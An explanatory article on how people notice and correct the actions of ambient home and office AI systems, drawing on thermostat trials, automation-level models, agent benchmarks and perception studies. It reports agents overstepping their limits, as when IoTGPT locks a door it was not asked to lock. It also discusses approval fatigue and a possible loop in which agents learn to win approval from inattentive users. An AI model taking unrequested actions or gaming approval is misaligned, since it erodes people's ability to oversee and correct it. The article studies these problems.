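# How people notice, question and override decisions made by ambient AI systems

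## What ambient AI systems are and what it takes to correct one

An ambient AI system is software that senses a place and acts in it, or on the people there, without anyone asking it each time. An *invocation* is a deliberate request that starts an action, such as pressing a button or telling a voice assistant to turn off the lights. The person who gives that command knows what happened and why. An ambient system acts without an invocation, so the people in the room may not know that anything has happened, or that software was behind it.

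The household example is the Nest, a learning thermostat released in the United States in late 2011. It builds a heating and cooling schedule from the changes people make to its *setpoint*, the temperature they tell it to reach. Yang and Newman report in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* that it takes about a week to produce a first schedule, which it then keeps revising. If its motion sensor detects no movement for about two hours, it switches to a temperature the owner has chosen for an empty house.

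In an office, motorised blinds come down when a light sensor on the façade reads above a threshold. They come down for everyone at that window, including people who wanted to keep the view.

The third case is a bed sensor. *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing* (Rogers, 2006) describes a residential care home where researchers used load sensors to track changes in residents' weight in bed. Caregivers could also infer from the readings how well someone was sleeping, and a huge jump in weight suggested that someone else had got into the bed. With an alarm attached, such a sensor can alert a nurse when a patient who should stay in bed gets up.

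The person who bought the thermostat can walk over and turn it. The patient, the office worker and the householder's visiting mother are *bystanders*, meaning that the system senses or affects them but they did not install it and may have no access to its controls.

### How these systems decide

The blinds follow a fixed rule that lowers them when the light exceeds a set level. Automations in Google's Home app have the same form. *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* (Oberoi, 2026) describes an editor in which people build them from starters, conditions and actions. Anyone who can open the editor can read and change such a rule, and the change stays.

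The thermostat bases its schedule on patterns in people's behaviour, so there is no written rule to look up and amend. Each turn of the dial is also data, and may change what the thermostat does next week whether or not the person meant it to.

In a *language-model agent*, a large language model chooses and carries out actions through devices or software. The ambient version is an overhearing agent, a term *Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) uses for an agent that follows a conversation between people and helps in the background. In this design, the developer supplies functions, such as reading or changing a calendar. The model generates text to reason about the conversation, then calls a function or does nothing. The text is hidden by default, on the assumption that people are busy talking and have no time to read it. That makes sense during a conversation, but it makes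 the agent's actions harder to correct because the text is the closest thing to a reason for them.

Zhu and Callison-Burch also sort these agents by what activates them. Some are always active, while others start when a rule is triggered (for example, when a meeting begins), when a person presses a button, or after the conversation has ended. In an earlier experiment they cite, an agent that waited for the user activated a fifth as often as one that was always active. Fewer activations mean fewer unwanted suggestions, but people also miss out on help in cases where they could not have said when they needed it.

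Home products on sale in late 2026 mix these methods, and their language models still mostly act only after someone speaks. Amazon (2026) launched new speakers for its assistant Alexa on 28 October. The new Echo Dot has a built-in hub that connects to lights, locks and thermostats, and one version of the larger Echo Studio has a camera that gives Alexa more information about the room. In all of Amazon's examples of camera use, though, a person starts the interaction by holding up a board-game box to hear the rules, showing the camera a cereal box to reorder, or opening the app to look in on the room from elsewhere.

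People can type a description of an automation into Google's Home app, which Google says turns it into a draft for them to edit and save. 9to5Google gives the example of a request to make an empty house look occupied at night. A language model writes the rule and a person approves it once, after which the fixed rule runs automatically. On its own initiative, Google's model mainly describes events, by captioning what the cameras record and compiling a daily summary. *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus* (Roepel, 2026) compared the two companies' assistants in November, largely on voice control, compatible devices and price.

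Home agents that listen all day and act on what they hear are not yet the norm, though much of the hardware for them is already in people's homes. The software can also change after installation. Google (2026) releases new capabilities and fixes every couple of weeks, so what a household has learned about its system may be wrong a few months later. Google writes the release notes with help from its Gemini model and warns that they may need correcting.

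### Computing that recedes from attention

Before ambient AI products existed, Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), wanted computers to vanish into the background of daily life. *The Computer for the 21st Century* (Weiser, 1991) uses writing and the electric motor as models. People absorb the information on a street sign without consciously reading it. A typical car of the time contained twenty-two motors, and an attentive driver might notice each one start but would gain nothing by it. Weiser expected every room to hold hundreds of computers, with doors that open only for the right badge and appointment diaries that fill themselves in.

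The motor is a slightly misleading model. A driver loses nothing by forgetting a wiper motor, because the driver switches it on and it does the same thing every time. An automatic blind lowers without the office worker doing anything, so if the worker also stops noticing it, nobody is well placed to say that it was wrong.

Weiser's own scenario gives people more control than his slogan suggests. His character Sal wakes to the smell of coffee because her alarm clock, triggered by her restless rolling, had asked "coffee?" and she had mumbled "yes". The clock recognizes only the words "yes" and "no". A sensor starts the exchange, but the coffee isn't made until she answers. Similarly, her office machines prepare to log her in when she enters the building but don't finish until she reaches her room. Both are examples of an *intervention point*, a moment and a place at which a person can change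 what the system does, and Sal's mumbled answer takes very little effort.

Fifteen years later, Rogers argued that the field should stop making calm its main goal, partly for technical reasons. People's actions and motives vary so much that a system acting on guesses about their wishes will often guess wrong. She mentioned an IBM project that produced a television that switched on when someone made eye contact with it, and imagined how annoying this would be for a reader who looks up from a book and stares into space. She doubted that context-aware systems would ever succeed outside highly constrained settings.

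She also asked whether people would still learn, remember and plan as well if their surroundings did these things for them, and who would decide which activities to hand over. She compared Sal to a Victorian aristocrat with a staff of invisible servants. She proposed replacing "proactive computing" with "proactive people", by which she meant technology that engages people in what they are doing and that they understand well enough to control.

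Part of the technical case is out of date, since a speaker that recognises a cereal box is now an ordinary purchase. But better recognition does not resolve Rogers's other questions, and it may make them more pressing, because people have less reason to keep watching a system that is usually right. *Reliance*, leaving a decision to the system without checking it, is sometimes justified and sometimes not, and the two feel the same to the user. Her remedy also has a drawback, since few people want to engage actively with their blinds. The practical problem is to keep the system in the background most of the time while leaving people able to step in when it errs.

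### What the machine misses and what the person cannot see

Before Weiser's article, a photocopier study at PARC had already shown why stepping in is hard. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) transcribed pairs of people talking as they used a large copier with a computerised help system. Her transcripts have separate columns for four things: user actions the machine could not register, user actions it could register, what it displayed, and the designer's rationale. Most of the talk, including nearly everything that revealed what the users were trying to do, is in the column for what the machine could not register.

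The transcripts show that the machine has access to only a small part of the person's actions and circumstances, and that the person has trouble recognising the machine's limits. Suchman called this asymmetrical access.

In one episode, two users wanted four copies of a document several pages long. The instructions were to load all the pages at once, but the users loaded only the first, as older copiers required. The sensors registered a document and the display moved on to the next step, which the users took as confirmation. The copier then made four copies of page one. One user asked aloud whether it had made four of the first and looked at the display, which showed that the copies had been made. She then loaded page two, but the help system's next step required an empty tray, so the users and the system were each waiting for the other. Suchman called this kind of trouble a garden path,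 and noted that by the time users discover the error, its source is difficult or impossible to reconstruct.

Users also made the opposite mistake and set about repairing a procedure that was working. They wanted five copies of a bound document, and when the copier made only one, they concluded that something had failed. It was producing a master copy first, as designed. People can therefore miss errors and also try to fix things that are right.

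Ambient systems widen both gaps. Suchman's users stood in front of the machine, paying attention to it, and had a display to consult. Yang and Newman point out that people mostly notice a learning thermostat's changes after the fact, if at all. More sensors would narrow the gap on the machine's side but not close it, since some preferences change and some events are too rare to form a pattern. The gap on the person's side depends on *legibility*, meaning how well people can tell what a system did, why, and what it will do next.

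### The correction chain

A person corrects a mistake by the system only if five things happen in order: the person notices the action or its effect, traces it to the system, finds a control, and uses it, and then the override holds. An *override* is an act by which a person stops, reverses or replaces one of the system's decisions. It holds if the system does not undo it while the person still wants it.

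The probability of correction is then a product:

P(corrected | wrong) = P(noticed) × P(traced | noticed) × P(control found | traced) × P(control used | found) × P(override holds | used)

Every factor on the right applies only to wrong actions, and each one after the first is conditional on all the earlier links having held. The equation is true by definition, because "corrected" here means that all five links held. It does not require the links to be independent, and it cannot predict anything by itself. It is useful mainly for finding where corrections fail.

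No factor can exceed one, so the product can never be larger than its smallest factor. If people notice one wrong action in ten, even the best override button leaves at least nine in ten uncorrected. A small increase in one factor raises the product by that increase times the product of the other four, so the same increase helps most when it is made to the smallest factor. Improving a control that people already find and use nearly every time achieves very little.

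Correction plausibly fails at a different step in each of the three cases. People notice a blind coming down and know what moved it, but the control may be on another floor or may not exist. The cause of an overheated living room is harder to trace, because it could be the weather, a relative, the learned schedule, or the electricity company changing the setpoint remotely to cut use at peak times (*demand response*). Even after someone turns the thermostat down, the schedule may turn it back up at six. With the bed sensor, a nurse who answers a *false alert*, an alarm for an event that did not happen, discovers the mistake at the bedside. If the alarm fails to sound when it should, there is nothing to notice until someone finds the patient on the floor.

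The chain also explains why the *override rate*, the share of a system's actions or events that people override, is hard to interpret. A low rate may mean that the system is nearly always right, but it may also mean that people do not notice, cannot find the control, or have given up.

One limitation of the formula, as the giving up suggests, is that its factors depend on one another. If the thermostat reverses people's changes every evening, fewer people will bother to make them next month, so a failure at the last link lowers the factor before it. Averages are misleading too, because the factors differ greatly between the person who installed the system and the guest in the spare room. The formula also leaves out time, and an hour's delay that is tolerable when correcting a room temperature may not be when correcting a missed fall.

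### Why consent is a separate question

Correction concerns a particular action that was wrong, while consent concerns whether a person agreed to let the system sense them and act on them at all. A dinner guest can correct a thermostat by turning it down without ever having agreed to its motion sensor. A household can also agree to something it cannot take back. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* states that once a customer switches a home to the new assistant, everyone there gets it immediately and the home cannot return to the old one, so one person can make an irreversible choice for the whole household.

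The clearest cases are those in which the system makes no mistake. Droid Life's *new google home updates crank up the speeds* (2026), which covers Google's May 2026 update, gives the example of asking the app when your wife got home. If the answer is accurate, the correction chain does not apply, because there was no wrong action. The wife may still object that she never agreed to have her arrivals recorded. Rogers raised the same difficulty about the care-home beds. The sensor may correctly detect that a resident has company, and the resident may not want the family to know.

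## Choosing which actions the system may take without asking

Designers settle part of the correction problem in advance when they decide how much the system may do without asking. For each action, they have five options: the system can do nothing, suggest the action, ask first, act and report, or act silently. For example, a thermostat that detects nobody at home could leave the heating alone, email the owner some cheaper schedules to choose from, ask permission to turn the heating down, turn it down and notify the owner, or turn it down without telling them.

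### Levels of automation and the price of control

The five options condense a ten-level scale by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) built that scale into a wider framework. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers alternatives, narrowing them to one suggestion by level 4, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. From level 8 upwards people may learn of the action only by asking, and at level 10 the computer ignores them.

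None of the five options corresponds to level 6, where the computer announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless someone vetoes it within a set time. If a blind beeps and waits ten seconds before moving, the worker at the desk can veto the move very easily, but a colleague who has gone for coffee has no chance to.

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided automation into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level. A single system therefore usually has several levels of autonomy. For example, a bed sensor may automatically weigh the patient continuously and work out that he is getting up, while a nurse decides what to do.

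The scale describes designs better than it predicts behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with another researcher that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The models arguably fit households even less well, since nobody there has the job of operator.

People may not want the lower levels of automation. In 2003, Barkhuus and Dey compared mobile phone applications that users set up themselves with two kinds that responded to the user's situation, one that left the decision to the user and one that acted by itself. People felt less in control with both responsive kinds but still preferred them. *User experience of automation on context-aware applications* (Nova, 2007) quotes Barkhuus and Dey's conclusion that users accept a lot of autonomy from an application as long as it is useful enough to make up for their limited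 control. They add that users who liked a service at first might become frustrated and eventually turn it off.

Barkhuus and Dey's finding concerns people's preferences about a phone, which has one owner who gets the convenience and bears the loss of control. In a shared house or office, one person may get the convenience while another loses control, so no single person makes the trade they describe.

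### Sorting the actions

Parasuraman and colleagues would judge a design mainly by its effect on human performance, and then by factors such as the automation's reliability and how serious the consequences of its actions are. For ambient systems, it helps to break these criteria into four questions about each action: how much harm it would do if it were wrong, whether someone could reverse it, whether there is time to ask first, and whether anyone would notice the error. The last question matters more here than in a control room, where someone is paid to watch for errors.

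| Action | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Time to ask | Would anyone notice? | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower an office blind | Lost view | Yes, given a control | Minutes | Yes, at once | Act; the movement is the report |
| Turn heating down in a house that seems empty | A cold occupant | Yes, within an hour or so | Hours | Yes, but slowly | Act and report |
| Change the heating schedule for the season | Weeks of discomfort or waste | Yes | Days | Perhaps, without knowing the cause | Suggest |
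| Unlock the front door | Burglary | No | A minute or so | Possibly too late | Ask first |
| Raise an alarm when a patient gets up | A wasted walk | Yes | Seconds | Yes, at the bedside | Act and report |

The answers interact. For instance, being able to undo an action helps little if nobody notices the error. When there is no time to ask, the system must either act or do nothing, and the choice depends on which mistake would be worse. A needless alarm sends a nurse to the patient for no reason, while a missing one may result in a broken hip. The system can act silently when a change is too small for anyone to care about, such as dimming a corridor light slightly. It should do nothing when an error would be grave and a prompt would not help the person spot it.

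The same action can also belong in different rows at different times. Turning off the heating is trivial in July but dangerous in January with a newborn in the house, so a designer has to sort actions together with the conditions under which they happen.

A small formula shows how the questions fit together. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong and *H* the expected loss from a wrong one, allowing for the chance that someone notices and reverses it. Let *r* be the probability that a person who gets a prompt catches the error, and *c* the cost of the prompt, including any delay. If people never refuse a correct action by mistake, asking is worthwhile when

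c < p × r × H

Suppose the system is wrong to move the blind one time in twenty, each error causes the worker 20 seconds of annoyance, and people catch 90% of errors when asked. The prompt is then worth 0.05 × 0.9 × 20 = 0.9 seconds. If answering takes ten seconds, the system should move the blind without asking. Now suppose the system is wrong to unlock the door only once in a thousand times, but the household would give 100 hours (360,000 seconds) to avoid the result. That prompt is worth 324 seconds, so the system should ask. These numbers are invented, and the harm from an error (*H*) is hard to estimate, but the two prompts differ in value by a factor of several hundred, so rough estimates will often do.

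The formula doesn't show that the cost *c* and the loss *H* can fall on different people. Whoever holds the phone bears *c*, and whoever is in the room bears *H*, so a householder may well be unwilling to take ten seconds to make a guest comfortable.

### Two field trials of heating

The best evidence for having a system suggest actions rather than take them comes from ThermoCoach, which recommended thermostat schedules. In *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues describe a twelve-week trial in American homes in the summer of 2014. All the homes received Nest thermostats and a monthly energy report. One group programmed the thermostat by hand, another used Nest's automatic scheduling and its automatic switch to an away temperature, and a third programmed it by hand but also received ThermoCoach's recommendations.

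The researchers put motion sensors and Bluetooth tags in the homes, and the software estimated when each home was likely to be empty. In August it emailed the ThermoCoach households their current schedule and three alternatives, with projected savings of 5%, 7% and 10%. The email also described the expected effect on comfort, using the phrases "barely change", "may decrease slightly" and "will decrease". Households could activate a schedule with one click or use another button to edit it.

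Eight of the 13 homes adopted a new schedule based on the recommendations. Six of the eight previously had no *setbacks*, periods when the thermostat relaxes its target to save energy. The ThermoCoach group saved 4.7% more energy than the manual group and 12.4% more than the automated group.

Going by the two percentages, the automated homes did worse than those whose owners did the programming. That is less surprising given that Brandon, Clapp and colleagues found no significant effect of smart thermostats on energy use across numerous statistical specifications. Still, the ThermoCoach trial was small and covered one summer, and 25 of the 36 households that the researchers interviewed included someone with a master's degree or doctorate. The trial also measured energy use, so it does not establish that people corrected more of the system's errors.

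A household made one decision, with 48 hours to think about it, and that decision governed the thermostat for weeks. Deciding on a rule takes far less effort than deciding on each action it produces. But the person must foresee how the rule will work out, which is presumably why the email included estimates of savings and comfort.

*It is too Hot* (Alan, Shann and colleagues, 2016) compared three designs of a heating system that adjusted the temperature to a changing energy price, varying whether the household or an algorithm set the rule for doing so. Thirty British households used the system for four weeks in early 2015, ten with each design. In the manual design, people set sliders for the temperature they wanted at each price. In the *direct learning* design, an algorithm inferred those preferences from people's adjustments. Pressing the plus or minus button only nudged its estimate,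 so moving the setpoint half a degree might take several presses. The *indirect learning* design used the same algorithm but held the person's chosen temperature for an hour before returning to its own.

Households with the manual design changed the setpoint from the home page 36.7 times on average, compared with 13.3 for direct learning and 18.5 for indirect learning. Alan and colleagues found no significant differences in use between the designs, and the standard deviation in the manual group was 52.8, larger than the average itself, so these averages are weak evidence that learning saves people work. The direct-learning households also changed their schedules most often, 47.8 times on average, so some of the work may have moved from the home page to the schedule.

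The interviews with 26 of the households are more informative. All the participants were happy for the thermostat to respond to prices on their behalf. One man said he was glad to let it take over "as long as it's very straightforward for me to override". Two people complained about temperatures the algorithm had chosen. One had come home to an overheated house, and the other wanted to make more of the decisions herself. Many users of the indirect design expected the previously saved temperature to return after their hour was up, but the algorithm chose a new one for the current price.

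None of the three designs asked before each change, so the trial cannot compare asking with acting. It does suggest that people mind changes made without asking less than one might fear when the temperature shifts by only a degree or two and the control is on a tablet in the living room. Alan and colleagues also describe their earlier agent for choosing electricity tariffs, which users could switch between manual, semi-automatic and fully automatic operation at any time. In a six-week study of 12 users, people took responsibility for bad outcomes when they could adjust the agent's autonomy flexibly. *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI* (Chandra and Navneet, 2025) says more generally that people should choose which decisions to delegate to a household system and be able to take them back.

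### Why asking about everything fails

Approving every action would take most people longer than working their own light switches. Consider a house in which the system takes 150 actions a day, counting every light, blind, fan and temperature change. At ten seconds a prompt, approving them all would take 25 minutes, with an interruption about every six and a half minutes over sixteen waking hours. If the system asks about only six selected actions, approvals take one minute a day. The other 144 actions still happen without approval, so the safety of this approach depends on how well the actions were sorted.

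Frequent requests take up people's time, but the larger problem is that people stop reading them. Someone who has approved forty requests to move the blinds will approve the forty-first without reading it, and may do the same with a request to unlock the door. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this approval fatigue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They report that users approve prompt after prompt to keep an AI agent going, and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

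Fatigue lowers *r* in the formula. If the chance of catching a wrongly unlocked door falls from 90% to 2%, the prompt is worth 7.2 seconds instead of 324, which is less than the ten seconds it takes. Pointless prompts about blinds can therefore make a valuable prompt about the door ineffective, which is the main reason to limit them.

Mitchell and colleagues do not report how often people approve requests without reading them, and much of their evidence comes from programmers supervising coding agents. A high approval rate would not show that people approve without reading, because they should approve nearly everything from an agent that is nearly always right. A better measure would be to plant a few wrong requests and count how many people approve. I expect people to approve requests unread at home too, but it is too early to say how often.

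### Whether a language model can tell when to ask

A designer can decide in advance which fixed rules may run without asking, but a language-model agent works out its actions as it goes, so it has to recognise doubtful cases itself. Two sets of tests from 2026 are relevant here. Both used models that developers have since replaced, so the scores are a better guide to what is hard than to current performance.

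*SMH-Bench* (2026) contains 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. In 150 of them, the request is ambiguous (for example, a remark that the dining room feels like a steamer), and the model must either find a sensible action or ask for clarification. The researchers tested 13 models in two ways. In one, the model received a summary of the home and answered straight away. In the other, it could query rooms and devices first.

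Looking first helped twelve of the thirteen models with ambiguous requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 61.3% to 91.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 72.7% to 92.0%. The category includes requests that a model can resolve by checking a sensor, so these figures don't measure how often the models asked, but they suggest that many apparent failures to ask are failures to look. When one model answered straight away, a main type of error was choosing wrongly between acting and asking, which the researchers attributed to acting on insufficient information.

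Setting up automations was harder. No model got more than 70.7% of these tasks right, and querying the home first made several of them worse. For ambient systems this is the more worrying result, because a misunderstood rule repeats its error every time it runs, rather than once as a misunderstood command does.

In all of these tasks, a person has said something to the system. An ambient agent may also have to notice a problem without being prompted. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 4,400 samples, half of them normal and half containing a simulated fault. Some samples are snapshots of a home at one moment, where the fault might be a heater and an air conditioner running at the same time. Others are sequences of events, such as a humidifier running while the humidity keeps falling.

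| Model | Faults caught, snapshots | Normal snapshots flagged | Faults caught, sequences | Normal sequences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.9% | 5.5% | 48.8% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 41.8% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6% | 47.2% | 91.0% | 78.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught nearly every faulty sequence by flagging nearly everything. GPT-5 flagged fewer sequences but missed half of the faulty ones. False alerts would be a bigger problem in real homes, where far fewer than half of sequences contain a fault. If one in a hundred did, GPT-5's rates would produce about 45 false alerts for each correct one. An agent that asked the householder about every suspected fault would use up its six prompts early in the day.

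The models were also poor at identifying which devices were at fault. Zou and colleagues scored the overlap between the devices a model named and the ones responsible, with 1 as a perfect match, and the best score on sequences was 0.365. Showing a person a prompt that names the wrong device may be worse than showing none, since it sends them to fix something that works. Giving the models a few worked examples raised their detection scores, but not to a level Zou and colleagues considered fit for real homes.

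Software built around a model can compensate for the model's poor sense of uncertainty by determining when to hand a decision to the user. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes IoTGPT, a home agent that splits an instruction into subtasks, turns each into device commands, and fills in settings from stored information about the user's preferences. Where it has no evidence of a preference, it picks a conservative default and flags the choice for review. It then runs the commands in a virtual copy of the home. If they fail, the model gets the error message and tries again, for up to about three to five rounds. If errors remain, the agent briefly explains the commands and the user corrects them in ordinary language. The user can also change a setting, and the agent stores the correction for next time.

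Yu and colleagues gather all this into a single final review to keep the number of prompts down. However, the virtual home misses some problems. It catches a command that the air conditioner does not support, but reports no error when the agent locks the door while someone is in the garden. On first use, between 8% and 22% of tasks, depending on the underlying model, included commands beyond those the instruction required. For instance, when asked to save energy when nobody was home, the agent also locked the door. Yu and colleagues regard many of these extra commands as potentially useful, and some users would agree. Others would want to be told about a lock separately, rather than at the end of a list about lamps. Yu and colleagues measured these rates with user feedback switched off, so the figures do not show how many extra commands a reviewer would catch.

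### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues treat approval fatigue as one part of a broader case against the way companies now build agents. They argue that someone has to supervise agents while they work, because agents make mistakes that neither advance testing nor a check of the final output will reliably catch. Supervision takes attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and enough skill to recognise a bad decision, and extended use of agents erodes all three. Human supervision therefore gives less protection than it appears to, and the protection shrinks with time. They also suspect a feedback loop: if developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will become better at getting approval from tired users.

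The claim about attention is the best supported, and it long predates language models. A design standard from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, warns that people cannot stay aware of a system's state if they are passive, and it requires designers to give them an active role. The feedback loop is more speculative. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential mechanism and do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

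The claim about skill applies to some users of ambient systems more than others. A programmer who stops writing code may lose the ability to judge it, but a householder who stops adjusting the heating can still tell when they are cold. They can, however, forget how the heating works and where to change it, which weakens the tracing and control links of the correction chain but not the noticing link. The claim applies more strongly to nurses and building managers, who could lose professional judgement.

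The slogan that oversight degrades the overseer combines two separate mechanisms. Repeated approval causes fatigue, which fewer prompts would relieve. People also lose skill when they no longer do the task themselves, and reducing prompts would not prevent that and might speed it up. A user who answers six well-chosen questions a day could stay alert but no longer understand how the house works.

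Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. That seems right for errors nobody sees, because people can't learn from them, but it is less convincing for errors people notice, such as a chilly living room. Another objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply in part that different users have conflicting needs. For example, two people in a home who want different temperatures will need a way to object however capable the agent is.

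Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include limiting what an agent may do without approval, reviewing related actions in batches, having people record their own view before seeing the agent's, rotating supervisors, and planting known errors to check that someone catches them. The limits and batch reviews suit a home well, but rotation requires staff. Monitoring how carefully people review is, as the researchers acknowledge, a form of surveillance, and few families would want a thermostat to do it.

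ThermoCoach may come closer to remedying the loss of skill in the home. In the interviews, Yang and colleagues found that weighing alternative schedules taught people about different strategies and challenged their beliefs about how well they were already doing. Choosing among schedules a few times a year exercises some of the understanding that answering a stream of yes-or-no prompts does not.

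## Making the system's actions noticeable

People have to notice a problem before they can correct it. A household that approved a heating schedule in August, for example, still has to notice if the schedule turns out to be wrong in October. People may notice some actions without help from the system because they can see, hear or feel the effects. Other actions, such as storing a recording or sending a message, have no effects that people can sense, so people find out only if the system gives a signal.

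### How far lights can dim before people notice

Much of the evidence about the senses comes from research on preventing blackouts. When demand for electricity approaches supply on a hot afternoon, an office building can help by dimming its lights and letting its rooms warm up. Researchers wanted to know how far it could go before the people inside noticed or objected. Newsham, Donnelly and colleagues, in *The Effect of Ramps in Temperature and Electric Light Level*, reviewed 20 studies of gradual changes in light or temperature, all but one of them in laboratories. These are five of the experiments:

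| Researchers | People | Speed of change | When people noticed | What people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kryszczuk and Boyce | 16 | Light fell over 3 seconds to 2 minutes | After a fall of about 20% | – |
| Akashi and colleagues | 24 | Light fell over 10 seconds | After a fall of 15–20% | 80% of people accepted a 20% cut |
| Tenner and colleagues | 20 | Light fell 8% every 3 minutes | – | On average, people intervened after a fall of 30–60% |
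| Griffiths and McIntyre | 32 | 0.5–1.5°C an hour | Even at the slowest rate | – |
| Berglund and Gonzalez | 24 | Up from 23°C at 0.6°C an hour | – | Over 80% of people accepted up to about 27°C |

For light that dims within a couple of minutes, the most consistent threshold for noticing is a fall of about 20%. Kryszczuk and Boyce found this threshold at every dimming speed they tried, whether or not people were doing mental subtraction. Shikakura and colleagues tested 55 people and found that attention did matter, with people missing changes of up to 8% when they had nothing to do and around 20% when they were doing office work.

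To notice dimming, people also have to remember how bright the room was before. In a test by Akashi and colleagues, described in the Lighting Research Center's *Reducing Barriers to Use of High Efficiency Lighting Systems* (2003), twelve people got used to 500 lux, a typical level for an office desk. They then closed their eyes for either 3 or 100 seconds and judged whether the light had changed. According to the summary in Elliott and Hu's *The detectability of vertical illuminance differences to optimize energy use* (2026), people detected a 20% cut after 3 seconds but needed a 30% cut after 100 seconds. Dimming that happens while someone is out fetching coffee is probably even harder to notice.

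Larger cuts in light can go uncorrected when the dimming takes many minutes. In a pilot study that Newsham ran in 2002, lights fell by 1% of full output every two minutes, and ten people with a dimmer control let them fall by between 13% and 80% before turning them up. Some may have noticed the dimming before they acted and not minded it. This spread is a problem in shared offices, where people sitting next to each other may object at very different levels.

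Agogino's University of California report *Intelligent Commercial Lighting* (2005) states that about half of occupants detect a 30% cut in light if the dimming is slow enough. This figure appears to be her reading of earlier studies, including one by Kryszczuk and Boyce and a pilot by Newsham. The trade publication FacilitiesNet presented it as the result of experiments, but Agogino did not test slow dimming. She designed a lighting controller, and her six test subjects rated light levels after a sound signalled that the level had changed.

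Recommendations from Canada's National Research Council, based on laboratory and field studies, give firmer support for a figure near 30%. *Dimming Demand* (DiLouie, 2013) reports that the large majority of people will not notice a 30% cut in lighting spread over half an hour or more, if the room has no daylight and they are not expecting it. With plenty of daylight, the figure rises to 60%.

In the newest experiment, at the University of Sydney, Elliott and Hu studied differences in light across a room at one moment. They seated 80 people in front of a white wall ten metres long, lit in five panels, and asked which panel was dimmest. People were best at judging the middle panels, even when they sat facing an end one. Elliott and Hu conclude that buildings can cut the light on walls by at least 10% in unoccupied areas, and by up to 25% in corners, without people noticing.

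"Without detecting it" is too strong. The researchers set the threshold at 60% correct answers, and guessing alone would give 20%. If people see the difference half the time and guess the rest, they score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so at the threshold about half of the judgements are real detections. The dimmest panel was also only 20% dimmer than the others, so any dimming threshold above 20% is extrapolated from a fitted curve.

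### Slow changes in temperature

Slower changes in light seem to be harder to notice, but temperature may work differently. Griffiths and McIntyre's participants noticed a drift of only half a degree an hour. Wyon and colleagues changed the temperature sixty times as fast and let eight people reverse the change whenever they felt too hot or too cold. The typical swing that went unnoticed was 5.6°C when people were resting and 9.2°C when they were doing calculations. Wyon and colleagues suggested that skin temperature lags behind air temperature, so a brief extreme is over before people feel it. A heating system that lets a room drift all afternoon may therefore be easier to notice than one that swings quickly around a comfortable average.

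Newsham and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed light and temperature together. They hired 62 people through a temporary-employment agency to spend a day working in a mock-up office. After lunch, half of them had their main desk lights dimmed by 2% of full output a minute while the room warmed by about 1.5°C over two and a half hours. At the mid-afternoon break, everyone reported whether the electric lighting had changed since lunch, with answers scored 0 for no, 1 for small changes and 2 for large ones. The group with dimmed lights averaged 0.59 and the control group 0.52, a difference that was not statistically significant.

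The control group's average score of 0.52 is surprisingly high, given that its electric lights had not changed. It means that somewhere between a quarter and a half of the group reported a change that never happened. Like Suchman's copier users, people both miss real events and respond to imaginary ones. A designer who dims the lights and asks people whether they noticed will learn little without a control group.

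The changes may still have affected people. Among those seated away from the windows, people in the warming room reported more distraction from temperature changes as the afternoon went on, while people in the control group reported less. The test was also undemanding, because people had felt slightly cool in the morning and the warming made them more comfortable.

In working buildings, researchers have mostly recorded complaints and satisfaction. The Canadian field study that DiLouie describes covered an open-plan office with 330 dimmable lights and a college campus with 1,850. Dimming them cut the lighting load by 14–23% on summer afternoons, and nobody complained. The Lighting Research Center's *Demand-Response, Load-Shedding Ballast System* reports a trial that dimmed lights by a third at five sites in New York State in 2010 and 2011. Surveys of 113 people beforehand and 88 during the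 dimming found similar views of the lighting at every site except a workshop that machined parts to very fine tolerances. Neither trial measured whether people noticed the dimming, and an absence of complaints is as ambiguous as a low override rate.

### How long people take to react at home

Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, studied reaction times using data from 27,764 ecobee thermostats, shared with the owners' consent. They report that people took a median of about 30 minutes to make a 2°F correction and about 15 minutes to make an 8°F correction.

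The thermostats recorded the setpoint and any movement in the home every five minutes. For each manual correction, Kane and Sharma measured the time since the previous setpoint change. They treated that interval as the time it took the person to become uncomfortable, and the size of the correction as the degree of discomfort. They counted a correction only if someone seemed to have been at home continuously since the previous change, and for less than two hours. Their main analysis used 1,410 single-occupant homes to avoid mixing different people's behaviour, but the full set of homes gave nearly the same times.

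For corrections that used more energy in the cooling season, they fitted this curve:

T = 0.54 × e^(−0.083d)

Here *d* is the size of the correction in °F and *T* is the median time in hours. The curve gives about 27 minutes for 2°F and 17 minutes for 8°F, and each extra degree shortens the time by about 8%.

The main limitation is that the calculation includes only people who acted. Suppose a schedule makes 100 homes too cold and ten people correct it, half of them within 30 minutes. The median is 30 minutes, and it would be the same if 90 people had corrected it at the same pace. The study therefore gives no estimate of the share of wrong actions that people notice, which is the first factor in the correction chain. The two-hour limit also excludes slow corrections, which shortens the median.

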